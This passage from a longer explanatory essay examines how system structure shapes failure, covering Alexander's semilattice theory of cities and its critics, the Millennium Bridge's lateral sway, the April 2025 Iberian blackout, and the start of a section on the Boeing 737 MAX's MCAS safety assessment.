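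This is good evidence that one set of boundaries can't fit all seven services, but it doesn't settle whether the neighbourhoods were useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of households use their own neighbourhood for each of the seven services, and that a household's choices are independent of one another. Then only 0.8^7, or about 21%, of households use all seven services inside their own neighbourhood. A planner could correctly point out that 80% of the links between households and services stay within the neighbourhood, even though, as Alexander could reply, about 79% of households depend on another neighbourhood for at least one service.

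Which figure matters depends on the decision. A council choosing where to put a small playground can probably ignore most of the links that cross the boundary, but if it is planning a main road between two neighbourhoods, those may be the links it needs to count.

Some of Alexander's other examples involve links that are clearly strong. He wrote that few Londoners could find suitable work near home, so the connection between workers and workplaces cut across the separate communities in the 1943 plan. A cruising taxi needs fast traffic to cover a large area, but passengers must be able to hail it from wherever they are walking. Completely separating pedestrians from vehicles may make both safer, but it prevents this kind of taxi service from working.

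Alexander admitted that he could not yet show plans or sketches of a city designed as a semilattice. He also warned against adding overlap for its own sake, because it can produce chaos as well as structure: "A garbage can is full of overlap." The right overlaps for a modern city would almost certainly differ from those in historic ones, so copying an old town wouldn't work. Planners can use his theory to see that a tree leaves something out, but not to choose which connections to add, and an extra connection can make everyone worse off, as Braess's paradox shows.

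### Harary and Rockey's reply

The mathematician Harary and the architectural researcher Rockey made the most careful early criticism of Alexander's thesis in *A city is not a semilattice either* (1976). They accept that a city is not a tree, but object to his claim that its natural structure is always a semilattice.

One complaint is that Alexander's units keep changing. At the traffic light they are newsracks, people and money; in the new towns they are clusters of houses; and in Middlesbrough they are the areas served by schools and clubs, then whole neighbourhoods when he draws the redevelopment plan. A tree of roads is very different from a tree of friendships, and a city can have one without the other. In Brasília the roads branch like a tree, but an official's friends may live in any superquadra.

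Harary and Rockey also object that Alexander judged planned and natural cities by different standards. He used physical layouts to show that the planned cities were trees, but for Cambridge he included activities such as drinking coffee. If he had mapped where the residents of Greenbelt met their friends, he might have found plenty of overlap there too.

They use Christianopolis, an imaginary walled city that Johann Valentin Andreae described in 1619, as the opposite case. When they draw its pedestrian routes as a network, they get a semilattice, even though the city's symmetrical plan looks rigid. A city can evidently have this structure because one person designed every part of it.

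They define the term by what lies above two units, whereas Alexander defines it by what the two units share. An office meets their definition if any two clerks have a single lowest-ranking manager in common. It fails if two clerks both report to the same two managers of equal rank, because neither manager is the lowest.

They argue that a grid of streets, like Manhattan's, is neither a tree nor a semilattice. In network theory a tree has no loops, and a walk round any block is a loop. Whether the grid is a semilattice depends on which way traffic runs. If all the streets are two-way, a driver can get from any corner to any other, so no corner ranks above the rest and their definition can't apply. If every street ran only south or only east, the grid would be a semilattice, because any two corners would have a single closest corner from which a driver could reach both.

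Under Alexander's definition, even an ordinary two-way grid can be a semilattice. If each street is a set of corners, two streets that cross share exactly one corner, and that corner is also a unit. Whether the same streets qualify therefore depends on the definition and on what the units are. This doesn't make Harary and Rockey's claim about grids correct, but it supports their more important complaint that Alexander never settled what his units were.

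### Mixed uses and measured streets

Jane Jacobs made a more practical case for overlap in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). She argued that a lively district needs more than one main use, such as homes and offices, so that people are on the streets at different times of day. She thought it also needs short blocks, a mix of old and new buildings, and a fairly dense population.

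Her point about timing explains why a café may need homes nearby as well as offices, which a land-use map can hide. Suppose a café needs 120 customers a day to survive. Nearby offices send 150 people at noon, but the café can serve only 80 of them in the lunch hour. Doubling the number of offices would lengthen the queue, but the café would still serve only 80. If the planners allow homes nearby and these bring in 50 people each evening, the café serves 130 a day and stays open for the office workers too.

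Jacobs's claim is easier to test than Alexander's theory, because researchers can count people on the street at different hours. But she relied mainly on close observation of particular neighbourhoods, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Mixed uses may make a street busy, but a busy street also attracts cafés and shops. Cheap rents, good transport or a wealthy population could produce some of the same pattern.

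Researchers have since tried to measure overlap from street maps. Nguyen, Alawadi and Al Hinai (2023), in *A Grid Is Not a Tree*, compared three areas of one square mile from each of seven Abu Dhabi neighbourhoods with three areas from each of 60 other urban areas around the world. They wanted to know whether a regular grid could also be adaptable. The architect Leslie Martin had argued in 1972 that it could, seeing the grid as a framework within which a city could grow in many ways, and he thought Alexander had been wrong to dismiss it. Nguyen and colleagues reply that Alexander never dismissed the grid, since he used Manhattan as an example of a city with overlap.

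They measured order by how consistently the streets in an area run in the same few directions. They measured adaptability by *betweenness*, the number of shortest routes between pairs of junctions that pass along a given street. They conclude that order, overlap and adaptability can coexist in a grid, and that a fine-grained grid is important for the quality of urban space. This agrees with Jacobs's preference for short blocks.

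Betweenness is a doubtful measure of overlap, though. If four junctions are joined in a square, there are six pairs of junctions, and each street carries an average of two of the six shortest routes, assuming equally short routes share the traffic. If the same junctions are connected as a tree, with one in the middle and three at the ends of dead-end streets, each street carries three routes. The tree scores higher because people have no alternative route. A busy street on such a map may be a place where many activities meet or just a bottleneck.

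The study also calculated movement from the street layout rather than counting people, so it can't show how much street life a finer grid would add. Mehaffy and Haas (2023) report in *Assessing the Complex Contributions of Christopher Alexander* that another paper in the same journal issue as the study acknowledges that more empirical work is needed to link measures of this kind to real phenomena. A city could help by allowing shops on some residential streets, counting pedestrians every hour before and after the change, and comparing the counts with those from similar streets where the rules stay the same.

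## London's Millennium Bridge

Engineers who design a footbridge usually treat the people on it as a load. They calculate how hard a crowd will push on the deck and check that the deck won't move too much, but they don't consider how its movement will affect the crowd. On London's Millennium Bridge, the deck's movement changed how people walked, and the designers hadn't allowed for that.

The bridge crosses the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern art gallery. It is a suspension bridge with unusually flat cables and three spans of 81, 144 and 108 metres from north to south. Two engineers from Arup, the firm that engineered it, describe the opening on 10 June 2000 in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Up to 100,000 people crossed that day, as many as 2,000 of them at once, and the deck swayed sideways whenever a large group was walking. Many people found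 it so hard to walk that they held on to the balustrades. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) puts the largest movements at about 70 mm on the centre span and 50 mm on the south span, while Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* gives 100 mm to either side. The sway died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed on 12 June for 20 months.

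### Why the designers missed it

Before 2000, footbridge designers worried mainly about vertical vibration. They assumed that a bridge's sideways response would be negligible, because the sideways force of a normal footstep is about a tenth of the vertical force and people in a crowd step at different moments (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021, *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*). Under the 2001 edition of the British loading rules, designers tested vertical vibration with a force of 180 newtons, about the weight of an 18 kg load, applied at the bridge's own frequency.

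Arup had allowed for some sideways force, and the bridge's vertical movement matched the firm's predictions. But the sideways force grew as the bridge moved. A force that was larger than expected but did not grow with the movement would have made the bridge sway only somewhat more than expected.

### How walking feeds the sway

When a person stands on their left foot, most of their body is slightly to the right of that foot, so the leg leans and pushes the deck to the left as well as down. On the right foot, the push is to the right. Belykh and colleagues use this to explain how people who aren't in step can still make a bridge sway. The figures below are for their average walker, who weighs 77 kg and has an effective leg length of 1.17 metres.

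1. Two people step down at the same moment, one on the left foot and one on the right. Each foot is 50 mm to the side of the person's centre of mass. Each person pushes the deck sideways with about 32 newtons, and the two pushes cancel.
2. A gust of wind or a chance run of footsteps moves the deck 10 mm to the left. Their feet move with it, but their bodies stay roughly where they were.
3. The first person's foot is now 60 mm out, so the push to the left rises to 39 newtons. The second person's foot is only 40 mm out, so the push to the right falls to 26 newtons.
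4. The pushes no longer cancel. About 13 newtons are left over, in the direction in which the deck is already moving.

Neither person has changed pace, but as the sway grows, people also adjust where they put their feet to keep their balance, which can add energy to the sway or remove it. In the simulations, walkers who judged their sideways speed against their fixed surroundings added energy, while those who judged it against the moving deck damped the sway. Laboratory experiments with virtual reality give some support to the first kind of behaviour, but a real crowd may contain both. The effect also depends on timing, and at some walking speeds people steady the bridge. Averaged over the range of speeds that Belykh and colleagues simulated, the crowd adds energy.

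Arup measured the average sideways force per person and found that it was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck. A damper also produces a force proportional to speed, but it pushes against the movement, so Arup's engineers called the walkers "negative dampers".

### The threshold

The bridge starts to sway strongly when the walkers add energy faster than damping removes it. Arup's formula for the number of walkers at which this happens is

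N = 8πcfM/k.

The symbols, as defined by Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, are:

- c is the damping ratio, the span's damping as a fraction of the amount that would just stop it swinging back and forth after a push.
- f is the frequency of the sideways sway, in cycles per second (Hz).
- M is the modal mass, the mass that effectively takes part in this pattern of sway, in kilograms.
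- k is the sideways force per walker for each metre per second of deck speed.

Let V be the peak sideways speed at the middle of the span. The deck moves less towards the ends, so its peak speed under a given walker is some fraction φ of V, and the walker's peak force is kφV. Power is force times speed, and over a full cycle it averages half its peak, so each walker adds an average power of ½kφ²V². If the span sways in the shape of half a sine wave and the crowd is evenly spread, φ² averages ½, so N walkers together add ¼NkV².

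Damping resists the sway with a force of 4πcfM times the deck speed, so it removes energy at an average rate of 2πcfMV². The two rates are equal when

¼NkV² = 2πcfMV²,

which gives the formula. V cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how far the bridge is already swaying. As Low and Burnton point out, doubling the sway quadruples both the energy added and the energy removed. The position of the crowd does matter. If everyone stood at the middle of the span, φ would be 1 and half as many people would be enough.

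For the north span before the repair, Strogatz and colleagues give M = 113,000 kg, f = 1.03 Hz and c = 0.0075. With Low and Burnton's suggested k of 300, the threshold is

N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73 people.

### The crowd tests

Arup held its first crowd test on the bridge in July 2000, with 100 people. The clearest published result comes from a later test on the north span, in December 2000. Newland, a Cambridge engineer who advised the trust that funded the bridge, describes it in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. People walked back and forth across the span while the testers gradually added more walkers. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, on a span that could hold perhaps 700. Then it grew so suddenly and violently that the testers stopped.

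The formula's threshold of 73 people is well below 166, and part of the gap comes from the test procedure. The sway grows slowly just above the threshold, and with 83 people on the span it would take nearly two minutes to double. Belykh and colleagues report that the testers added one person every seven seconds on average, so many more would have joined before anyone noticed a change. Low and Burnton say that the sway sometimes also needed a trigger, possibly wind, even when enough people were walking.

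This delay can't explain most of the difference, however. When Strogatz and colleagues corrected for it in their own model, the threshold fell by only 6% to 12%. The formula's inputs are a bigger problem. Low and Burnton proposed the k of 300 as a single value for designing footbridges in general, but a k of about 132 would match the test. The damping is uncertain too. Belykh and colleagues use a figure for the same span that is 2.7 times as high, which would raise the threshold to about 195. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to what makes a bridge safer than to exactly how many people it can take.

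### Did people have to walk in step?

Arup's engineers thought that walkers fell into step with the bridge because it was more comfortable. Strogatz and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, borrowing methods that scientists had developed for fireflies and other biological oscillators. Each simulated walker has a natural pace, and the swaying deck shifts the timing of the walker's steps. People whose natural pace is close to the bridge's frequency lock on to it and feed the sway. The others drift in and out of time and, on average, add nothing. In this model, the sway and the synchronised walking appear together, at a crowd size of

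N = 4cK/(πGSP).

Here c is again the damping ratio, K is the stiffness of the span and G is the greatest sideways force one person exerts, about 30 newtons. S measures how strongly the sway shifts a person's timing, and P measures how many people naturally walk at the bridge's frequency. Their values give about 149 people, close to the result of the crowd test, but they had no independent measurement of S and chose it to fit that test. The model's estimate of the size of the sway, about 20 mm, is better evidence for the model. It matches the largest sway in the test, although the testers stopped before the movement had levelled off.

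Four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson wrote that the problem had little to do with walking in step. He compared it to several people standing up in a small boat and making it rock more as they try to balance. The Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) reported that John Macdonald, an engineer at the University of Bristol, also challenged the walking-in-step explanation.

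Belykh and colleagues, who include Macdonald and one of Strogatz's co-authors, tested the idea with three models of walking. In the first, the timing of each person's steps is fixed, so the walkers can't synchronise with the bridge. The bridge still began to sway strongly once the crowd had cancelled its damping. In the third, people synchronise very readily, but they did so only after the sway had begun. An earlier study with this third model had lent some support to Strogatz's explanation. That study kept the crowd at a fixed size and ran each simulation for a long time, whereas Belykh and colleagues added people one by one, so they could see whether the sway or the synchronised walking came first.

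Observations also favour the newer explanation. People normally take about two steps a second, which pushes a deck left and right once a second. Yet part of the sway on the Millennium Bridge's centre span was at 0.49 Hz, so people would have had to walk at about half their normal pace to stay in step with it. Low and Burnton report that in tests at 0.48 Hz, people showed signs of a snaking walk like the one used on a ship. People walking this way follow a path that curves with the deck and can keep up a normal pace. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, Macdonald recorded crowds causing two patterns of sway at once, neither of which matched their average walking frequency.

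Video from opening day shows people rocking from side to side with the bridge, but Belykh and colleagues point out that this is movement of the head and upper body, which doesn't prove that their feet were landing in time with it. *Dynamic Results* (Taylor 2002), an article by a manufacturer of the dampers later fitted to the bridge, says the pedestrians' motion seemed purely random. The north-span test doesn't show whether people fell into step with the bridge on their own, because the testers told them to walk at the speed that matched it.

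Sensors on people's waists did detect some synchronisation on Japan's Maple Valley bridge, though the walkers drifted in and out of time. Synchronisation may also make a sway worse once it has started. The dispute continues, and *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*, a recent survey of the field, still attributes the Millennium Bridge's sway to people locking into step.

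Both explanations call for more damping, so which one was right made little practical difference for the Millennium Bridge. It could matter for a bridge that sways at 0.4 Hz. Hardly anyone walks that slowly, so a designer who believes that people must fall into step to cause a wobble might leave out the dampers, which Belykh and colleagues warn would be dangerous.

### The repair

Arup considered stiffening the bridge to raise its sideways frequencies above about 1.3 Hz, which it judged too high for walkers to excite. For comparison, the fastest-marching unit in the British Army pushes a deck sideways at 1.17 Hz. The centre span's frequency was 0.49 Hz and would have had to roughly triple. Because frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, the span would have had to be at least nine times as stiff, and the extra structure would have spoiled its slender appearance.

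Arup added damping instead. Contractors fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 tuned masses of one to three tonnes each, which swing against the movement of the deck. Most of the tuned masses were a precaution against vertical vibration. Arup aimed to raise the sideways damping from about 1% or less of the critical level to between 15% and 20%. According to the formula, a damping ratio of 15% would raise the north span's threshold from 73 people to about 1,460, twice as many as the span can hold. A newspaper headline during the closure put the cost of the repair at £2 million.

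Two thousand people crossed the bridge three times on 30 January 2002, each time at a different speed. According to Newland, the vibration was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened to the public the following month.

### What an earlier test could have revealed

Several bridges had swayed sideways under crowds before the Millennium Bridge did. The table gives five of the earlier cases that Belykh and colleagues collected. Yet less than three weeks after the Millennium Bridge opened, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) attributed the sway to a "previously unrecognised" phenomenon.

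| Bridge | Year | Sideways frequency | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlach, Germany | 1972 | 1.12 Hz | 300–400 people |
| Auckland Harbour, New Zealand | 1975 | 0.67 Hz | A demonstration |
| Exhibition centre, Birmingham | 1990 | 0.7 Hz | People leaving events |
| Toda Park, Japan | 1993 | 0.9 Hz | Up to 2,000 people |
| Solférino, Paris | 1999 | 0.81 Hz | Pedestrians, number not given |

Engineers had published descriptions of some of these cases, but the reports were not widely known. Arup found none that measured the force, so a designer who had read them would have known of the risk but could not have calculated a safe number of people. Five years after the bridge opened, *Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation* (Živanović, Pavić and Reynolds, 2005) still described an update of the design codes as overdue.

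A crowd test before the opening could have exposed the problem, but only if the crowd was large enough or the testers measured the right thing. As with the two teams' corrections, whether the sway settles or grows depends on which side of a threshold the system is on. A trial with 100 people on the north span would probably have shown a small, harmless sway, and the engineers might have taken this as evidence that the bridge was safe.

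Measuring the damping would have given a much earlier warning. Newland's analysis implies that each extra walker removes the same amount of damping. If 166 people remove all the damping from the north span, 50 people remove about 30%. Engineers could have started a small sway with a mechanical shaker, calculated the damping from how long the sway took to die away with 0, 50 and 100 people walking, and extrapolated to the number of walkers at which the damping would reach zero. They would have had to repeat the test on the other two spans, which swayed at lower frequencies and moved more often on opening day.

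## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Power plants in Spain had reacted to high voltage by disconnecting from the grid, which pushed the voltage higher for the plants that were left, much as people on the Millennium Bridge had reacted to the sway in a way that increased it. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written by 49 experts for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind on the European grid. The panel also examined whether the power plants had followed their rules, and its findings were mixed.

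### What holds the voltage steady

*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Too much voltage damages equipment, so power plants have protective relays that disconnect them when it gets too high.

The grid carries two kinds of power. *Active power*, measured in megawatts (MW), lights lamps and turns motors. *Reactive power*, measured in megavars (Mvar), does no net work. It flows back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse in every cycle of the current. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, while producing reactive power raises the voltage.

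A power line does both. Each of its wires produces a net amount of reactive power of roughly

Q = 2πf(CV² − LI²),

where f is the frequency (50 Hz in Europe), V is the voltage between the wire and the earth, and I is the current. C and L are the line's capacitance and inductance, which describe how readily it stores energy in its electric and magnetic fields. At a certain current the two terms cancel. If the current then halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power but produces as much as before, and the surplus raises the voltage. This is why high voltages are most common when the grid is lightly loaded, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, points out.

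Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so each region needs its own equipment to absorb it. When one plant stops absorbing it, the voltage rises at neighbouring plants even if their own operation hasn't changed, so no single plant can guarantee a safe voltage at its own connection.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had two main ways to absorb a surplus of reactive power. It could connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that are either on or off, or rely on conventional power plants, which can vary how much they absorb. Most wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power. Such a plant, if it absorbs 20 Mvar while generating 100 MW, absorbs only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already rising.

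### From the oscillations to the collapse

That morning was sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. The voltage had varied more than usual since about nine o'clock. An early sign of trouble came between 11:04 and 11:09, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations and railway transformers at two of them disconnected, although the voltage on the transmission grid was within its limits (Red Eléctrica, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025).

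At 12:03, power and voltage across the peninsula began to swing up and down about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica traced this oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. The panel blamed unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. From 12:19 to 12:22, large parts of the European grid swung against one another in a slower oscillation.

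The Spanish and French operators had an agreed protocol for damping oscillations, and it worked. But its measures also raised the voltage:

- Operators cut Spain's exports to France by 1,300 MW in total and began cutting those to Portugal by 545 MW. The transmission lines then carried less current and absorbed less reactive power.
- They connected extra lines, which had an immediate effect on the voltage.
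- To reduce exports, the market chose the cheapest offers, mostly from solar plants in the south. As these plants generated less, they also absorbed less reactive power.

The oscillations had pulled the voltage as low as 375 kV in places, so Red Eléctrica disconnected some shunt reactors. When the voltage recovered at 12:22, its staff began reconnecting reactors by hand. They also told a gas plant in Andalusia to start up to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

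The table combines the panel's times and figures with Power Magazine's summary of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
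| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses. |

The Granada disconnection shows the mechanism most clearly. According to Red Eléctrica, the site had been absorbing 165 Mvar. The voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV after the site disconnected. The three groups of disconnections removed about 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. This total is uncertain because Red Eléctrica could identify only 834 MW in the last group but estimated from the fall in frequency that it had lost about 1,150 MW.

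Rooftop solar panels contributed too. Data from two manufacturers linked rises in the transmission voltage to panels switching themselves off. Houses that had been using their own solar power then drew electricity from the grid, which left less to send along the long-distance lines. Grid operators could not monitor or control most of these small systems.

The automatic defences were built for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. When a shortage makes the frequency fall, they disconnect customers to restore the balance. They worked as designed, but disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, and Red Eléctrica says this spread the voltage problem into northern Spain. The direct-current link also worked as configured. Operators had set it to send a constant 1,000 MW to France, as the protocol for damping oscillations required, and it continued to do so while Spain ran short of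 power.

The official scale for classifying grid incidents is suited to slower events, because it counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. An extract from the final report, published in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, so the rise didn't count. The collapse that followed cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

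### Did the parts meet their specifications?

Most renewable plants came under Royal Decree 413/2014, which required them to keep a fixed power factor. Red Eléctrica found that they missed this requirement in about 22% of cases, mostly at low output. But the panel's main criticism was that the plants didn't respond to voltage at all, and the rule didn't require them to. Even a plant that followed the rule raised the voltage whenever it generated less. UKERC adds that renewable plants can control voltage but had not been set up to do it.

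Conventional plants had to control the voltage under a rule called Operating Procedure 7.4. Three nuclear plants and seven gas plants were responsible for this that day, according to Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout*. The rule required a plant's reactive power to match a reference value in at least 75% of hourly samples. The panel found that several large plants fell short, although it left open whether some had exemptions. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre España noted that the panel didn't explain why.

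The 75% rule would have been a weak safeguard even if every plant had met it. A plant could miss its target for six hours a day and still comply, but the grid went from normal operation to collapse in about 90 seconds. The rule also didn't specify how quickly a plant should respond to a change in voltage, and a plant that missed the target faced no penalty.

Many protection settings broke the rules. A 2020 ministerial order requires plants connected to the 400 kV grid to stay connected at 440 kV for at least an hour, and to withstand brief rises to 480 kV. Some older plants only had to tolerate 435 kV. The panel found that some relays had lower thresholds than the rules allowed, and some disconnected their plants instantly, without allowing time for a brief rise to pass.

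A relay can also protect its own plant correctly while the plant breaks its obligations to the grid. Red Eléctrica considers the Granada disconnection improper because the voltage where the site joined the transmission grid was within limits. It suspects that the voltage was too high on the other side of the transformer. The transformer had probably been adjusted for the low voltages during the oscillations, and may not have readjusted quickly enough as the voltage recovered. This is an inference, and the panel could not establish the cause of every disconnection. According to pv magazine, fault records were unavailable for some of them.

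Better settings would not have removed all of the danger. Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spain's limit left a margin of between zero and 5 kV before a plant could lawfully disconnect. The Granada disconnection alone raised the local voltage by at least 6 kV. If the grid had been running at its upper limit, a similar loss could have started a cascade even if every plant met its requirements. On 28 April, however, the first disconnections happened at voltages well below that limit.

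It is harder to say whether Red Eléctrica met its own obligations. The operator decides each day how much conventional generation it needs to control the voltage, and it maintains that conditions at noon fully complied with the rules. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reports that the Spanish government's committee found failures in the operator's planning, too little capacity for voltage control, and plants that disconnected too early. ENTSO-E's panel confirmed that the automatic defences had met their requirements, but its report expressly assigns no liability.

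### The operator against the generating companies

Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single important component, a standard known as *N-1*. Red Eléctrica argued that the blackout went far beyond this standard, and counted failures up to N-12. Its list includes the oscillations, the conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power, and a series of improper disconnections. By its account, it had scheduled enough plants, but the plants didn't perform as required.

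Compass Lexecon and INESC TEC (2025), a consultancy and a Portuguese research institute, presented the generating companies' side of the argument. They thought it unlikely that so many plants would fail at once without a system-wide cause. They also pointed out that overvoltage had become more common in recent years, and quoted Red Eléctrica's 2023 admission that it didn't have enough tools to prevent very high voltages.

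Their first point shows a weakness in the N-12 count. If three independent failures each have a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given hour, the chance of all three happening in that hour is one in a billion. The disconnections in Spain were not independent, because each one raised the voltage for the next plant. Twelve failures in a chain like this are much less surprising than twelve independent ones, and an operator that plans only for independent failures will underestimate the risk.

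The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Red Eléctrica was right that conventional plants had underperformed and that some plants had disconnected too early. But the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which supports the generating companies' complaint about the system as a whole. Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, had made a similar point in 2025, saying that earlier action on voltage could have kept the system from reaching the point of no return (Balkan Green Energy News, *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout*, 2025).

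The panel found that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid even with much more *inertia*, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide and most solar plants don't. This agrees with Red Eléctrica's analysis and contradicts the popular explanation that a lack of inertia was to blame.

The panel had some ties to the dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records that experts from Austria and Hungary led it, but that its members included representatives of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator. Red Eléctrica still denied any wrongdoing after the report came out, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

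### New rules for voltage control

Red Eléctrica had asked for an update to Operating Procedure 7.4 before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator to approve it. It wanted every plant capable of controlling voltage in real time to do so, with penalties for those that didn't. PV Tech's *After the blackout* describes the move to let renewable plants provide this service. Most plants above 5 MW connected since 2020 already have the equipment because Spain's grid code required it, though not every plant above 5 MW will qualify.

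This mainly changes the interface between the plants and the grid. A solar plant can keep the same panels and power converters, but it must now adjust its reactive power to the local voltage rather than to its own output. It can then absorb more reactive power when a neighbouring plant disconnects.

On 24 June 2025, the cabinet also approved a decree-law to strengthen supervision of the sector, including checks on whether companies meet their obligations, according to *El Gobierno aprueba un paquete de medidas para reforzar* (2025) from MITECO, Spain's energy ministry. A decree-law needs parliament's approval to remain in force.

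The panel's voluntary recommendations go further. Correcting relay settings and making small solar systems tolerate brief voltage rises would change the parts. Limiting the normal voltage to 420 kV would change the interface and leave a margin of 15 to 20 kV, enough for two or three rises the size of Granada's. Central coordination would also improve, because operators would automate the shunt reactors and see their reactive power reserves in real time.

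Plants that control voltage on the same grid need some coordination. If neighbouring plants all try to correct the same deviation in full, they can overshoot, much like the two teams that kept adjusting to each other's settings. Engineers usually prevent this by making each plant correct only part of the deviation, but the right share changes as lines and other plants connect and disconnect.

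## The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators approve an airliner by checking its functions against a long list of rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the new aircraft then crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died while recovering bodies. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

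Many power plants in Spain had broken their rules. By contrast, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's approval had followed the regulations, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

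### Why the MAX had MCAS

The MAX competed with Airbus's A320neo and burned less fuel than earlier 737s, partly because of its new engines, which had larger fans and needed redesigned casings. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Aviation rules limit how an aircraft may handle as it approaches a stall, and the MAX risked breaking them.

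Boeing's solution included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the back of the stabiliser. To avoid having to do this constantly, they can *trim* the aircraft by using electric switches to tilt the whole stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, it can overpower the hinged surfaces.

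The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted.
2. If an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold, which depended on the aircraft's speed, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
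3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor worked, pushing the nose down lowered its reading, so MCAS stopped. A broken sensor could keep giving a high reading however far the nose dropped, so MCAS would push the nose down again each time the pilots raised it.

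### The safety assessment

Boeing's engineers asked what would happen if each function failed and rated the effect. The rating determined how rare the failure had to be and how much protection the design needed. The table gives the usual limits and the ratings Boeing gave to four failures.

| Rating | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | MCAS stops working |
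| Major | 1 in 100,000 | MCAS activates wrongly in normal flight |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | MCAS activates wrongly in rarer flight conditions |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | One angle-of-attack sensor fails and the other gives a false reading |

The second rating mattered most in the crashes. It depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, counter it with the column and trim switches, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. That procedure includes flipping two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing's pilots tried the failure in a simulator, but the engineers simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not a broken sensor or the other alerts it would cause.

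Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. This figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies to support the guidance. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected.

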